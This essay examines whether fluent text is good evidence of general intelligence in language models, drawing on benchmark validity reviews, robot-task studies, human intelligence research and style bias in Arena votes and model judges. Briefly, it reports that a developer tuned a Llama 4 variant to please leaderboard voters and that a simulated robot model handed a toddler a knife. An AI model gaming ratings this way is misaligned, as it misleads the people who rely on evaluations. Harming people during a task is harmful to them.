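# Verbal fluency as a proxy for general intelligence in language-model evaluation

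## The inference from fluent text to general intelligence

In language-model evaluation, verbal fluency is the ability to produce well-formed, apt text. Language models learn from large collections of writing to predict how a text continues. People judge them mostly by what they write, either from impressions formed in conversation or from scores on written questions. Many then take a high score as a sign of general intelligence, an ability that would carry over to most kinds of mental work. In that case they are using fluency as a proxy, something measured in place of a quantity that is harder to measure.

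Psychologists use "verbal fluency" in a narrower sense, for performance on a timed test in which a person names as many fruits, or as many words beginning with B, as possible in thirty seconds or a minute. Oates (2020), in *Verbal fluency*, considers 10 to 15 words in thirty seconds reasonable. The score depends on several things, including the size of a person's vocabulary, how quickly they can search it and even how many kinds of fruit they have come across. Oates adds that producing words quickly is not a measure of intelligence. With language models, the relevant sense of fluency is the everyday one.

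*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on errands such as using a small wheeled robot with a camera to find a delivery of butter by the front door and take it to a colleague. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, against 95% for people steering the same robot. Nearly any adult would find such an errand far easier than an examination in law or medicine, so someone who saw a model outscore most graduates on those examinations might assume that it could also do the errand.

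Newer models do better. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that a humanoid robot directed by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, explored an unfamiliar kitchen and later fetched a person's tablets from a drawer there. However, its makers had so far shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives November results for ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, but no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. The manager's assumption would have held for walking but not for laundry, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the examination marks.

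### The four steps

Written out, the manager's reasoning runs as follows:

1. The text reads well, or the answers are correct.
2. The score therefore reflects an ability.
3. That ability is general.
4. The model will therefore do well on tasks unlike those in the test.

Readers tend to take good style as a sign of good sense. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes how people credited even Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, with intelligence and intentions. How much this tendency affects an evaluation depends on the scoring method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare language models, and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a fixed key. Human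 ratings played some part in 13.0%, and another language model acted as judge in 17.1%. Elegant wording cannot make a wrong answer match the key, but it can raise a rating and influence the opinion a user forms in conversation.

A model may also answer correctly because it has memorised the answers. Training data includes much of the web, where examination questions are available. Mahowald and colleagues warn that models trained on the test sentences, or on similar ones, get highly inflated scores. Researchers call this leak of test material into training data "contamination". It probably affected GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues point to a significant drop in performance when models were given newly written problems of the same kind.

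A model can also answer a new question correctly for a bad reason. For instance, it may learn that one sentence tends to follow logically from another when the two share words, and its score may fall to chance once the test-makers remove the overlap. Even developers acting in good faith add to the problem, because years of work on one popular benchmark favour techniques that suit that benchmark.

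Benchmarks can also underestimate a model's ability. Of the benchmarks in the review, 21.1% required answers in a specific format, and a model that gets the format wrong loses marks for something other than the ability being tested. Despite these problems, most AI researchers report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

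### Benchmarks and construct validity

Bean and colleagues adopt a definition in which a benchmark consists of a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. GSM8K, for example, is meant to represent multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to give short answers to word problems from school mathematics, and its metric is exact match. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so the score serves as a proxy for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A bathroom scale has high validity as a measure of weight but very little as a measure of fitness, however precise its readings are.

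Test-makers often leave this link unexamined. A review by 29 experts found that only 53.4% of articles offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review covered papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 and excluded benchmarks that companies publish on their own, so its percentages may not apply to the tests that laboratories advertise today.

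A test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but ask for greater clarity when its results are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Such a move from "an ability" to "a general ability" can fail even when every answer is obtained legitimately. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition that pupils sit without calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how it would do on problems with larger numbers, even though these are much closer to AIME questions than everyday tasks are. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise in a single general factor. Establishing whether the same holds for models requires separate evidence.

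### Tasks that text never tested

A model with broad ability may still lack what a new task requires. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had to program a four-legged robot. Two teams of Anthropic employees without robotics expertise had attempted the same job in August 2025. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, such as connecting to the robot's camera, the faster team took 181 minutes in total and the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds. But when the robot had to fetch a beach ball, the model's program moved it behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start with too little control to get it there.

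People who steered the robot by hand had managed this, after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting each push. Written programming exercises test the coding that the model did quickly, but not that kind of correction. The human volunteers who tried to write an autonomous fetching program also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded.

*Project Fetch* also contains evidence for the inference. In August 2025 the earlier model Claude Opus 4.1 could not complete the tasks on its own and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later its successor did most of the work alone, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general scaling, without a concerted effort to improve robotics skills. If they are right, an ability developed elsewhere transferred to a task that nobody had trained for. The account comes from the developer and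 rests on three trials, but a tenfold or greater advantage on every task that a human team had completed is hard to attribute to chance.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday scenarios, once as written hypotheticals and once with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary use, and they tested safe conduct, not intelligence. Still, a model's good written answer about a situation was weak evidence that it would behave well when acting in it.

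Failures with robots also need careful interpretation, because the model always works through a harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, for example, each model practised a task five times, then began every scored attempt with only the notes and code it had written during practice. The same models might have scored differently under a different memory rule.

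*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes an experiment by the non-profit organisation RoboCurve that shows how much a model's harness, the software through which it acts, can affect its results. OpenAI's Astra directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in 10 of 10 with modified software that let it set movement speeds and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4 minutes. Ten attempts with each version is a small sample for the success rate, but the change in speed is large. Because the model was the same throughout, results of this kind describe the model together with its harness.

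The term "language model" now covers systems that do more than process text. Claude models take in images as well as text, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues note, and current models act through tools. Opus 4.7 wrote and ran code on a laptop plugged into the robot. In the kitchen that Berliner Zeitung describes, GPT-6 Astra chose where the robot should look and used five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, while a separate computer worked out the arm movements. A score on a benchmark whose questions and answers are both text therefore covers only part of what these systems take in and do.

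### Formal and functional linguistic competence

Mahowald and colleagues give the best-known statement of the idea that writing well and thinking well can occur separately. They divide the command of a language into two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the language's rules and patterns. An English speaker uses it to write "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep", even though the singular word "bedroom" stands next to the verb. Functional linguistic competence is the use of language to reason, draw on world knowledge and get things done. A person who says "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" has to go beyond grammar by knowing that the law sets a minimum age, comparing it with 15 and drawing the conclusion.

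In one of their examples, models recognised the correct form of the sentence pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". But when told that the syntax had improved, they could have trouble inferring that the semantics had improved too.

Mahowald and colleagues base the division on evidence from the human brain. Scans show that a network of areas responds when people hear, read or produce sentences but stays largely inactive during arithmetic, logic and music. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention critics who think the division relies too heavily on one type of brain scan, and others who doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated. *Large Language Models* (2023)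 defends the distinction as useful whether or not one accepts its grounding in the brain. That seems right for evaluation, because an evaluator needs only the possibility that one ability is strong while the other is weak.

Hanna and colleagues then looked for the division inside the models and found that it was partial at most. They searched five models for the circuits behind ten tasks, five formal and five functional. A circuit is the smallest part of the network that can do a task when the rest is disabled. Formal and functional circuits shared few components, but the formal circuits also shared few with one another, so the models contained no single language module like the one Mahowald's group sees in the brain. A second measure gave the division more support, since a circuit for one formal task did better at other formal tasks than at functional ones.

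### The two fallacies

Mahowald and colleagues use this distinction to identify two mistakes. The first is to assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, so that a system able to write long, coherent text must also have rich knowledge and sound reasoning. People make this assumption because, until recently, every fluent writer was a person, and people's sentences do reveal a good deal about their minds. Alan Turing based his 1950 test of machine intelligence on that link. The second mistake is to assume that whatever is bad at thought must be bad at language. Critics make it when they see a model fail at arithmetic or common sense and conclude that it has nothing to teach anyone about human language. The two assumptions are logically equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other, and a single system that writes well but reasons badly refutes both.

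In 2023 Mahowald and colleagues believed that language models had stronger formal than functional competence. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 failed at multiplication and other operations on large numbers. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, the 2024 journal version of their article, still described performance on functional tasks as spotty. In 2025 Hanna and colleagues wrote that recent models reasoned markedly better because of intensive further training after the initial learning from text, though they still saw a gap between formal and functional competence. GPT-3's arithmetic results therefore describe an earlier generation of software, not the models of late 2026.

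The distinction does not depend on those results, but it covers only part of the manager's mistake. It is a reason not to infer good thinking from good prose. Answering medical examination questions correctly, without having memorised the answers, takes world knowledge and reasoning, so a model that does this has functional competence as well as fluency. The manager misjudged how far that competence extends.

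## Why verbal ability predicts general intelligence in people

In people, verbal ability is a fairly good guide to general intelligence. Someone with a large vocabulary usually does better than average at mental arithmetic, at puzzles with shapes and at school. For some purposes, a vocabulary test that takes a few minutes can replace a full intelligence test. Anyone who takes a language model's good prose as a sign of intelligence is making the same inference about a machine. Whether that inference is sound depends on whether the reasons these abilities go together in people also apply to models.

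### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. The pattern covered classics, French, mathematics and even the ability to tell musical notes apart. Later researchers found it in almost every collection of mental tests given to a broad sample of people. Psychologists call it the positive manifold, meaning that all the tests correlate positively with one another. People who were good with words might instead have been worse than average at arithmetic, for example if time spent on words came at the expense of numbers.

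Spearman proposed that scores on different mental tests are correlated because a single quantity contributes to performance on all of them. Psychologists call this quantity the general factor, or g, and calculate it by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few unobserved quantities that could account for the correlations among many tests. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in test scores that the factor accounts for. If two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on g.

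The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) is a widely used intelligence test in which a person completes a series of short subtests. Canivez and Watkins (2010), in *Investigation of the Factor Structure of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, analysed results from 2,200 people aged 16 to 90, a sample that closely matched the US population. They calculated these loadings for the ten core subtests:

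| Subtest | What the person does | Loading on g | Variation that g accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Solves number problems mentally | 0.74 | 55% |
| Vocabulary | Explains what words mean | 0.70 | 49% |
| Digit Span | Repeats and reorders digits | 0.68 | 46% |
| Similarities | Explains how two things are alike | 0.67 | 45% |
| Block Design | Copies a pattern with blocks | 0.66 | 44% |
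| Matrix Reasoning | Completes a pattern of shapes | 0.66 | 44% |
| Information | Answers general-knowledge questions | 0.65 | 42% |
| Visual Puzzles | Picks the pieces that form a shape | 0.64 | 41% |
| Coding | Copies symbols from a key at speed | 0.58 | 34% |
| Symbol Search | Scans for matching symbols at speed | 0.54 | 29% |

Vocabulary ranks second, only slightly ahead of repeating digits or copying patterns. When Canivez and Watkins repeated the analysis with more subtests, vocabulary's loading hardly changed. It was 0.69 for 1,800 people under 70 and 0.70 for 400 people aged 70 or over.

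About half of the variation in Vocabulary scores is therefore unrelated to g. Most of that half, 31% of the total variation, comes from a narrower verbal factor, which Vocabulary shares mainly with Similarities and Information, so verbal tests predict one another better than they predict anything else. The correlation between Vocabulary and Similarities gets 0.70 × 0.67, or about 0.47, from g and another 0.27 from the verbal factor. The correlation between Vocabulary and Block Design gets a similar 0.46 from g but almost nothing from the verbal factor.

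These shares depend partly on the method. Canivez and Watkins used a procedure that credits variation to g first and assigns what remains to the narrower factors. They chose it because performance on any subtest reflects both g and narrower abilities.

### Vocabulary as a short intelligence test

*The Validity of the Information and Vocabulary Subtests of the WAIS* (Feingold, 1982) collected studies of the original WAIS to see whether Vocabulary could serve as an intelligence test by itself. Vocabulary predicted outcomes such as college grades, education and job performance as well as the full IQ score, which combines it with ten other subtests. The median correlation was 0.38 for both. However, seven of the eleven outcomes were grades or level of education, and people who learn easily from words have an advantage at school.

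Vocabulary had a median correlation of 0.70 with other verbal tests but only about 0.5 with non-verbal ones, such as completing patterns or copying figures. Feingold also cites a correlation in the mid 0.80s between Vocabulary and the full IQ score, but this overstates the relationship because the Vocabulary score is part of the IQ score.

Another often-cited figure is a correlation of about 0.71 between adult IQ and scores on a ten-word vocabulary test. The test is part of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Respondents choose the meaning of each word from a list. Khan's *WORDSUM & IQ & the correlation* traces the figure to a 1980 article by Lee Wolfle and points out that it is an estimate from a statistical model, whose method readers may dispute.

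According to Twenge (2019), the ten words come from the Gallup-Thorndike Verbal Intelligence Test, which is separate from the WAIS. Khan instead describes them as part of the WAIS Vocabulary subtest. If they were, the correlation would partly be that of a test with itself. With only ten questions, one lucky guess can noticeably change a person's score, so the test is better for comparing large groups than for judging individuals.

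### What a correlation of 0.7 allows

Test-makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. Suppose that vocabulary and IQ correlate at 0.7 and that somebody's vocabulary is 2 standard deviations above average, higher than that of about 98% of people. The best estimate of that person's IQ is:

100 + 15 × 0.7 × 2 = 121

It is 121 and not 130 because the correlation is imperfect. People with exceptional vocabularies are, on average, less exceptional in other respects. Individuals also vary around the estimate, with a standard deviation of:

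15 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 10.7

If scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of people with this vocabulary have an IQ between 110 and 132. Only one in five reaches 130, and about one in forty falls below 100. Without the vocabulary score, the best guess would be 100 with a spread of 15 points, so the score reduces the uncertainty by less than a third. The score is useful to a researcher comparing thousands of people, but it is too imprecise for an important decision about one of them.

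Feingold found a correlation of about 0.5 for non-verbal tests. At that correlation, the same vocabulary gives an expected score of 115, with a spread of 13 points. Even in people, verbal ability predicts performance less well the less a task depends on words.

### Three explanations of the correlation

Psychologists agree that the correlations exist but disagree about what produces them. Spearman's successors often assume a common cause, perhaps some property of the brain that affects how quickly or reliably it handles information. On this view, a person with more of this property solves more puzzles and also learns more words from the same reading. People learn most words by inferring their meaning from context, so someone with a large vocabulary has solved many small problems of this kind.

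Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, showed that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. Each test may draw on many separate processes, and two tests will correlate if they share some of them. If two tests each depend on ten independent and equally important processes, five of which they share, their scores will correlate at 0.5. In a recent version, process overlap theory, the correlations come mostly from processes that many tests need, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention.

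In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. For example, reading well helps a child learn more from a mathematics textbook, and reasoning well helps the child work out more unfamiliar words. By adulthood the abilities correlate, even though they have no single common cause.

Factor analysis cannot show which of these accounts is correct, because each could produce the loadings in the table. A test can therefore load highly on g even if no single thing in the brain corresponds to g.

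Studies of ageing offer some evidence, but they do not settle the matter either. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies comparing people of different ages consistently found steadily lower scores among older people on non-verbal problems and timed tasks, while verbal scores held up. If every score depended directly on one present ability, they should all have fallen together. A common cause remains possible if vocabulary mostly reflects learning from long ago. In that case, a 75-year-old's vocabulary is better evidence of past learning than of how well that person would solve an unfamiliar problem today.

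### The population behind the figure

The formula in the worked example describes the people whose scores went into it. It may not fit a different group, or the same country a few decades later. Dorius, Alwin and Pacheco (2016) examined the ten-word test in 20 national surveys since 1974. Psychologists widely report that intelligence-test scores rose over the past century, but the vocabulary scores did not follow that trend, and the researchers found no sign that changes in the test's structure were responsible. If both trends are real, a fixed formula for converting vocabulary scores into IQ would have missed the rise.

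The formula would misjudge some people. An engineer who started learning English last year might know few of the ten words, so the formula would give her a low expected IQ. It would give a high one to a Scrabble player who has memorised long word lists, even though memorising them did not improve his arithmetic. Both acquired their vocabulary differently from most people in the sample, who heard and read one language from childhood.

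A language model differs from the sample much more than the engineer or the Scrabble player does. It acquired its vocabulary by learning to predict text, from far more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. People have limited time and books, so they have to learn efficiently to know many rare words, which is one reason why knowing them is informative about intelligence. A model's training text, however, contains even rare words many times. There is also no reason to assume that a model's vocabulary grew alongside its arithmetic or spatial skills, as a child's does.

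The human results can't be used to estimate a language model's IQ, because no language models were in the sample. If a model scored 2 standard deviations above the human average on the ten-word test, the calculation would correctly give an IQ of 121, but the model might be better or worse at other tasks than a person with that IQ. To find out how well vocabulary predicts other abilities in models, researchers would need to measure both in models.

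### Reasoning without language

The formula's errors can be even larger for people with brain damage. If a stroke left someone with a vocabulary score 2 standard deviations below average, the formula would predict an IQ of 79. Yet some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language, reason as well as they did before the damage.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many such cases. Besides the arithmetic and chess that Mahowald and colleagues mention, people who have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar can work out causes, find their way around and understand what somebody else believes. The researchers who studied them checked that the damage affected language itself and not just hearing or the control of speech. Some patients lose reasoning as well as language. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute this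 to the two systems being close together in the brain, where one injury can easily damage both.

Logical reasoning was a harder case, partly because most logic problems come in words. In 2026 Hope Kean, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published a study that combined brain scans with tests of people with aphasia. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, reports that they scanned 29 healthy adults. They first located each person's language network, the set of brain areas that respond to language, by having the participants read sentences and then lists of made-up words. The participants then did three kinds of task in the scanner:

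- **Finding a rule.** They saw two lists of numbers and had to work out what turned one into the other, such as reversing the order.
- **Judging an argument.** They read premises and decided whether a conclusion followed from them.
- **Solving a pattern puzzle.** They worked with grids of geometric shapes.

The language network responded strongly to ordinary sentences but hardly at all to the reasoning tasks. The rule and pattern tasks instead activated the multiple demand network, a set of areas active during many kinds of difficult task. Judging arguments activated a different set of areas at the front and top of the brain. Michalowski, in *Separating logic and language*, calls this surprising because many scientists had expected the multiple demand network to handle logic in general. The result counts against the idea that g is in one place, since even two kinds of logical reasoning used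 different areas.

Kean and colleagues also tested two people whose strokes had left them with profound aphasia, and compared them with 40 adults without brain injuries. One solved 76% of the rule problems and the other 98%, in line with the comparison group, and both scored well above the average for their age on the pattern puzzles. According to Michalowski, they could also explain the rules they had found by gesturing or sketching.

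A scan can show that the language areas have little activity while somebody reasons, but only a person who has lost language can show that reasoning survives without it. The two patients did not judge verbal arguments because they could no longer read the sentences, so the study has only scans as evidence for that kind of reasoning. Two people are also a very small group, though even one person who reasons normally with little language shows that it is possible.

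These findings are compatible with the correlation between vocabulary and IQ, which concerns differences between people. Aphasia instead shows which parts of one person's mind can work alone. Similarly, people with long arms usually have long legs, but someone with a broken leg can still use their arms. The findings are evidence against one version of the overlap account, in which people solve pattern puzzles with the same language areas they use to define words. A common cause could still have shaped both abilities, or each could have helped the other develop during childhood, before they came to operate separately.

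### Fluent language with low general ability

The opposite case, good language alongside weak reasoning, is closer to the worry about language models. The best-known example is Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. Most people with it have a mild or moderate intellectual disability and great difficulty with spatial tasks such as copying a pattern with blocks, but many are talkative and use expressive, sometimes unusual words. A stranger who judged them by conversation alone could easily overestimate how well they manage money or find their way around a town.

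Fedorenko and colleagues say that language appears close to typical in Williams syndrome and Down syndrome. They argue that even where researchers find subtle problems, the basic capacities to understand words and build sentences are intact. They add that schizophrenia can affect reasoning without affecting language, and that some people with brain damage have trouble solving problems but keep full command of language.

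The evidence from Williams syndrome is less clear than the evidence from aphasia. Children with Williams syndrome usually start to talk late, and many researchers find that their grammar is about as good as their general level of development would suggest. Their speech stands out partly because their spatial ability is so much weaker. The condition therefore supports the conclusion that a person can hold a fluent conversation and still have serious difficulty with tasks that most adults find easy, but it does not show that language can develop fully while everything else fails.

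### Language during childhood

All the participants in Kean's study were adults who had learned to reason long before the experiment, and the two patients had grown up with language. Perhaps people need language to learn to reason, even if they can later reason without it.

Several experiments fit this idea. Fedorenko and colleagues describe studies in which young children compared relations better after adults gave them suitable words. For instance, the children found it easier to attend to size when an experimenter called a large object "daddy" and a small one "baby". Teaching a word or symbol for "same" has had similar effects, even in other primates. Some researchers also report that practice with sentences such as "Anna thinks that the shop is open" helps children understand that other people can hold false beliefs.

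Fedorenko and colleagues offer two replies. First, brain scans suggest that language and reasoning use separate areas by about the age of four. Second, some deaf children with hearing parents spend years with little or no language, because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. These children can still learn mathematics, follow chains of cause and effect, and build a rich knowledge of the world.

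The scans of four-year-olds do not show whether complex thought requires language, because by that age children have been using language for years. The deaf children are stronger evidence that it does not. But Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that going without language harms many aspects of cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning. Children learn a lot about the world from what other people tell them, and a child without language misses much of this.

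Language therefore seems to help thought develop without being essential to it. This fits the mutualism account, in which good reading supports other learning, and may explain part of the correlation between vocabulary and IQ. Adults may benefit too. Dolan notes that language might help people hold information in mind during a difficult task, as when someone repeats a phone number while looking for a pen.

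### From brains to machines

The separation in people is a reason to test a model's reasoning directly, but it is not evidence that any particular model reasons badly.

Nothing about the brain shows that a system cannot learn to reason from text. The human language network does not handle arithmetic, but a language model can use any of its parts for whatever reduces its errors in training, and much of its training text consists of people working through problems. Kean makes a similar point in Dolan's article, saying that the separation in people does not mean complex thought requires it, and that artificial systems may reach similar abilities in very different ways. Hanna and colleagues looked for separate circuits in models and found only a partial division, which suggests that at least some models do not follow the human arrangement closely.

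A model does not need a brain-like separation between grammar and logic to reason well, and having one would not guarantee that it does. Its results on problems it could not have memorised are better evidence of what it can do than its internal layout.

Aphasia can also lead people to make the opposite mistake. Michalowski notes that people often take a patient's difficulty in communicating for a difficulty in thinking, although people with aphasia can still solve sudoku puzzles or run the family's finances. Marking a model down for the format of a correct answer is a similar mistake.

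## How fluent wording raises the ratings of human and model judges

Human and model judges can also make the opposite mistake and give a model extra credit for how it writes. This happens most easily with preference ratings, where a judge picks the better of two answers without an answer key.

### From votes to ratings

The best-known preference ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

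Operators of such sites usually turn votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the probability that A wins a comparison is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A has a strength of 0.8 and B has a strength of 0.3, the difference of 0.5 means A should win about 62% of the time. The operators choose the strengths that make the votes they collected most likely. This lets them rank two models that were never compared directly but were compared with some of the same other models. They often convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning.

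The formula does not account for why people voted as they did. A vote for A's answer raises A's strength whether the voter chose it because it is correct, because it is easier to follow, or because it looks as if more work went into it.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how much an answer's appearance can affect its ratings. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, asked users of its chat application to compare two answers during ordinary conversations. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that had more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

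Most of these conversations were also fairly easy. Coding made up 12.4% of the requests and reasoning tasks 4.0%. Claude models that spent extra time thinking beat their ordinary versions on hard requests, but there were too few hard requests to give these models a consistent advantage in the ranking. Two models could therefore differ considerably in reasoning and still get similar ratings.

### Style control

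LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind Chatbot Arena tried to separate the effect of style from the rest. It added terms for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c × s))

Here s is the difference in a style feature between the two answers, and c is the weight of that feature. The group estimated the weights from the votes along with the strengths. For length, s starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (0.02). The group did the same calculation for headings, bold type and lists, which models write in Markdown, a simple set of formatting marks. It then rescaled the features so that their weights could be compared.

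Length had a weight of 0.249, far more than lists (0.031), headings (0.024) or bold type (0.019). In the example above, if A's answers are usually one unit longer than B's on the rescaled measure, length accounts for about half of A's lead of 0.5. A would then win only about 56% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

Correcting for style noticeably changed the August 2024 ranking. Grok-2-mini and GPT-4o-mini, two small models that had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell to 18th and 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first, so its lead did not depend on style alone.

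LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better, in which case the length term wrongly lowers the model's score. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the length of answers at random while keeping the content the same.

Style control can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for selected features. When Arena later added emojis and emotional tone, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The negative answers probably won because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. For those users a harsh tone is part of a good answer, so style and substance can be hard to separate.

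### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

A developer that knows what voters like can train a model to produce it. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which reached second place on the leaderboard. The Decoder reports that it dropped to fifth with style control switched on. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters.

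The ordinary version, which Meta had released to the public, ranked about 32nd, according to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. Tone may explain more, since the experimental version also lost ground when Arena adjusted for emojis and sentiment, but the versions may have differed in substance too.

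*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the release. Every rating contains some luck, so a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will usually publish a rating that is too high, even if all the variants are equally good. Style control does not correct this, but it has become standard. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view in late October 2026.

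### Models trained to imitate ChatGPT

Votes alone cannot show whether a well-written answer is correct. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) could check this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* because they tested the same models with human raters and against known answers. They further trained small, openly available models on answers from ChatGPT, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Other developers had done the same and claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT at little cost.

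About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Imitation training, however, lowered scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17 to 10 and a 13-billion-parameter model from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models did not improve on tests of general knowledge or programming either.

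The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, they used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, but with the most training this rose to 81%. The share of their answers written in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One answer comparing two machine-learning methods had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. A rater who did not know the subject would have had trouble noticing the errors.

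The raters were partly right, because the training did make the models much better at following instructions and staying on task. Gudibande and colleagues think the lower test scores came partly from a mismatch between conversational training and the form of the tests. That could explain why scores fell, but not why raters judged the models nearly equal to one that knew much more.

The experiment used models from 2023 and fairly simple training methods, so it is weak evidence about what imitation can achieve today. Even then, a narrower kind of imitation worked. The researchers trained the same two models on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test, which raised the models' scores to 22 and 27. The lasting finding is that raters could not tell from ordinary conversation how much less the imitation models knew.

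### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. When Gudibande and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so replacing people with a model did not expose the problem.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how style affected five model judges, using pairs of answers that should have tied. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used Markdown. In another set, one answer was a padded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. A judge with no preference would score 0, and one that always chose the formatted or longer answer would score 1.

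| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make a text easier to read, so preferring it is not always a mistake. To compare the models with human readers, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time, which suggests that those models favored formatting much more than readers did. The fifth model, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53%.

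Preferences for length varied more. Three judges favoured padded answers and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavoured them. But all five nearly always chose a complete answer over a truncated one, so they could evidently detect missing content.

These figures need replication because they come from one independent researcher and small sets of answers. The paper also contradicts its own results in one passage, which states that all the judges preferred shorter answers. The judges are older models, and newer ones may behave differently. The general problem is well documented, however. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts the known biases of model judges into 12 types, and *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of model alignment.

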